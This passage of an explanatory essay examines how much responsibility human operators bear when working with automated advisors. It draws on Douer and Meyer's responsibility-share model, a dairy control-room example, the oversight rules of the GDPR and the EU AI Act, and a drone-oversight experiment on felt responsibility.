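Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model leaves out time. For a weapon that attacks within seconds, what it is set to do when nobody responds may matter more than anything the model includes.

### A factory where the best operator always obeys

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the responsibility share to an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor reports that a tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a short circuit makes a sensor report that a tank is empty when it still contains milk. Flushing that tank ruins the milk, which costs 5,040 shekels on average.

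The operator can check by walking to the tank, climbing a ladder and looking inside. This takes 15 minutes and delays production, at a cost of 750 shekels if the tank is empty. Operators estimated that they could judge correctly about 90% of the time whether a tank was empty, mainly by remembering when they had last filled it.

That is far too unreliable to act on. The factory gets nearly 3,900 correct alerts for every false one, so when an operator suspects a false alert, there is still a 99.8% chance that the tank is empty. Flushing it costs an expected 11 shekels or so, and checking it about 748. An operator who checked every suspicious alert would make about 390 unnecessary trips a month, costing the factory some 290,000 shekels, to save at most one tank of milk. Checking would save money only if the operator's judgment were wrong less than once in 580 cases. The best policy is therefore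 to obey every alert, which makes the operator's responsibility share zero.

Douer and colleagues then asked five people at the factory to judge an operator in three invented incidents.

| Incident | Loss in shekels | Control-room operator's judgment | Other staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys a false alert on a tank filled half an hour earlier | 10,000 | Mostly correct, low responsibility | Wrong, full or nearly full responsibility |
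| Obeys a false alert on a tank filled some hours earlier | 2,000 | Mostly correct, low responsibility | Three assign partial responsibility, one full |
| Suspects a false alert and checks, but the tank is empty | 750 | Correct, low responsibility | Mostly correct, but three still hold the operator responsible for the loss |

The staff were hardest on the operator who followed the best policy and more lenient towards the one who departed from it. Douer and colleagues compare this to the fundamental attribution error, but they describe the answers as anecdotal. The first two incidents differ both in the size of the loss and in how plausible the alert was, so we can't tell from the answers which mattered.

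The staff also had a better case in the first incident than the calculation suggests. The shift supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank usually lasts four hours. Anyone who knew this had much stronger evidence than an operator's usual 90% guess. The supervisor complained that the operator could have called to ask. A call would have taken almost no effort, but the calculation included only flushing the tank or walking to it. Obeying was the best general policy for choosing between those two options, but not necessarily the best response to that alert.

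### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. If the exception rests on a contract or consent, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The article sets no minimum for how much the human must contribute.

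Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at Université Grenoble Alpes, suggests in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that organisations planning human oversight can draw on the GDPR. The AI Act itself is more detailed. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, override that output in any particular situation and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

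In signal detection terms, understanding a system's capacities and limitations would include knowing its hit and false-alarm rates, which an operator needs to set the right cutoffs. The power to override corresponds to final authority. But Article 14 does not require overseers to have evidence of their own or a minimum level of sensitivity, so an overseer could have all the required controls but no good reason to use them.

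The warning about automation bias also covers only excessive reliance on the system, but weak operators in the inspection experiments overruled the strong advisor too often. A reminder not to rely on the system could make such operators' decisions worse, although it might help operators whose advisor is poor or shares their errors.

Article 14 is stricter for remote biometric identification, where the organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law may waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. The second person is a useful check if their errors are independent of the first person's and the system's. If the system and both people compare the same two blurred photographs, the same resemblance may mislead all three.

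These requirements do not apply yet. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and migration will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

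Regulators will also need a way to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it remains difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system well enough. A minimum responsibility share would be a bad standard, because a company could meet it by giving operators a worse advisor or by hiring operators who overrule a good one at random.

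### Rare overrides and unrecorded knowledge

An average over all cases can hide a few very important interventions. Suppose an operator follows the advisor except in one case in 10,000, when the operator overrides it to prevent a disaster. If the advisor's two verdicts are equally common, the operator's responsibility share is only 0.15%. The share would be the same if each intervention prevented only a minor loss, because entropy depends on how often actions occur and not on their consequences.

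Douer and Meyer partly answer this with their measures for a single past event. By these measures, an operator can supply most of the information behind one decision even when the advisor is the better detector. However, the measures do not include the value of preventing a disaster, so someone deciding whether to keep the operator needs to compare the expected payoff with and without the operator, including the rare cases.

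That comparison must also include the operator's mistakes. Even the ideal operator in the weapon example lets three real targets go for every six harmless objects they save. Real operators with a much better advisor do worse. The argument from rare disasters therefore depends on evidence that operators can recognise a disaster. Douer and Meyer note that designers often keep people in the loop for unexpected events that those people may be unable to handle.

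A related objection is that operators know things the model leaves out, as the supervisor at the dairy did. An operator's d′ is an average, and in some cases the operator may have information that makes them almost certain. They may also notice that conditions have changed in a way that makes the advisor's past accuracy irrelevant. This is consistent with the theory, since Douer and Meyer say that people contribute significantly when they have independent sources of information or choose actions better than the machine. But it limits what one can conclude from a laboratory task in which the operator knows only the length of a rectangle.

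### Causal, legal and felt responsibility

Even an accurate measure of causal contribution would not settle who should answer for an outcome. Douer and Meyer give the example of UBS, a Swiss bank that reported in 2011 that it had lost over $2 billion through unauthorised trading. The bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems, and its chief executive and the co-heads of its equities business resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring a warning, since anti-fraud systems produce many false alarms. Ignoring one alert may have been reasonable given what the staff knew. But an executive can have a duty to make sure the bank handles warnings properly, and that duty doesn't depend on how much the executive contributed to one decision.

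Douer and Meyer treat causal responsibility as one input to legal and moral judgments. They refer to comparative negligence, under which courts divide damages according to each party's contribution. The responsibility share cannot directly determine that division, because a share of zero for the dairy operator does not show how much of the loss to attribute to the sensor's manufacturer, the maintenance staff or the managers who tolerated a monthly fault.

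People's own sense of responsibility is a separate matter. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Six possible actions appeared each time, but for some participants a simulated AI system disabled those it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

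After the last flight ended in a crash, participants with only one available action felt less responsible for it than the others did. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood it less well. Those with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly from one another. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change significantly with the number of actions.

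Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing felt responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. The finding also shows that felt responsibility is a poor measure of influence. Participants left with two actions after the AI had eliminated the other four felt about as responsible as those with all six. Participants with a choice also felt more responsible for the final crash than those without one, though it was unavoidable because the researchers had arranged for every action to fail.

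Faas and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit this by offering a pseudo-choice, such as one between a sensible action and a useless one. In their experiment, accuracy improved only when a single action was left, which was also when participants felt least responsible. The participants were not trained overseers and nobody could get hurt, so professionals might react differently.

### What a designer can change

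An operator has reason to disagree with the advisor only if they have evidence that the advisor does not already use. At the dairy, the control screen could show every operator when each tank was last filled, which only the supervisor knew. Providing independent evidence takes money, time and training, and an operator whose evidence is weak adds very little to a much better advisor. A computer that could combine the same evidence with the advisor's full score would make better use of it. Independent evidence is therefore a good reason to keep a person only if the person can obtain or interpret it better than software can.

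Matching the advisor's and operator's criteria prevents the advisor from giving verdicts suited to priorities other than the operator's. The designers, operators and organisation must agree on how bad each kind of error is, and adjust the advisor whenever prevalence changes. Matching also usually reduces the operator's share of responsibility. It may be morally objectionable too, because it would remove a safeguard when a weapon operator values civilian lives more highly than the designer did.

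The best criterion for an advisor working alone is not always best for the pair. The advisor's verdict affects only items for which the operator's evidence falls between the two cutoffs, so the designer should set its criterion for those items:

β_adv = β* × P(between cutoffs | noise) / P(between cutoffs | signal)

The operator's cutoffs depend in turn on the advisor's criterion, so the designer has to adjust the cutoffs and the criterion together. In the main version of the inspection task, with β* = 1, the two probabilities are equal when the advisor's criterion is also 1, and nothing needs to change. If only 20% of items are defective and both detectors have a d′ of 1, the best criterion is 2.7 for the advisor alone but about 1.5 for the pair. It is lower for the pair because the operator confidently accepts many intact items without the light, so defects make up about 31% of the items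 that the light decides.

With the same payoffs as before, this operator would earn 478 points per 1,000 items alone, 537 with the stricter advisor and 548 with the more lenient one. But when the operator is absent, the more lenient setting lowers the advisor's own score from 478 points to 429. The best setting also changes if the operator gets tired or somebody else takes over. Operators may also mistake a lenient advisor for an insensitive one, as participants did in the inspection experiments.

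If the operator still adds nothing, the factory can remove the role. Douer and Meyer argue that people who contribute very little may lose motivation or interfere more than they should, and that both reactions probably make the system worse. At the dairy, an automatic flush at every alert would have the same result as an operator who always obeyed the alert, and that person could do other work. But nobody would be there to remember that a tank had just been filled, and the factory would have to decide in advance who is responsible for any ruined milk.

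Article 14 will require some human oversight of high-risk systems in the European Union, but except for remote biometric identification, it does not require a person to approve every case. An organisation could let the system decide and assign someone to check samples of its decisions, watch for changes in its error rates and stop it when necessary. That person would do work that the system does not already do, but might discover a fault only after it had affected many decisions.
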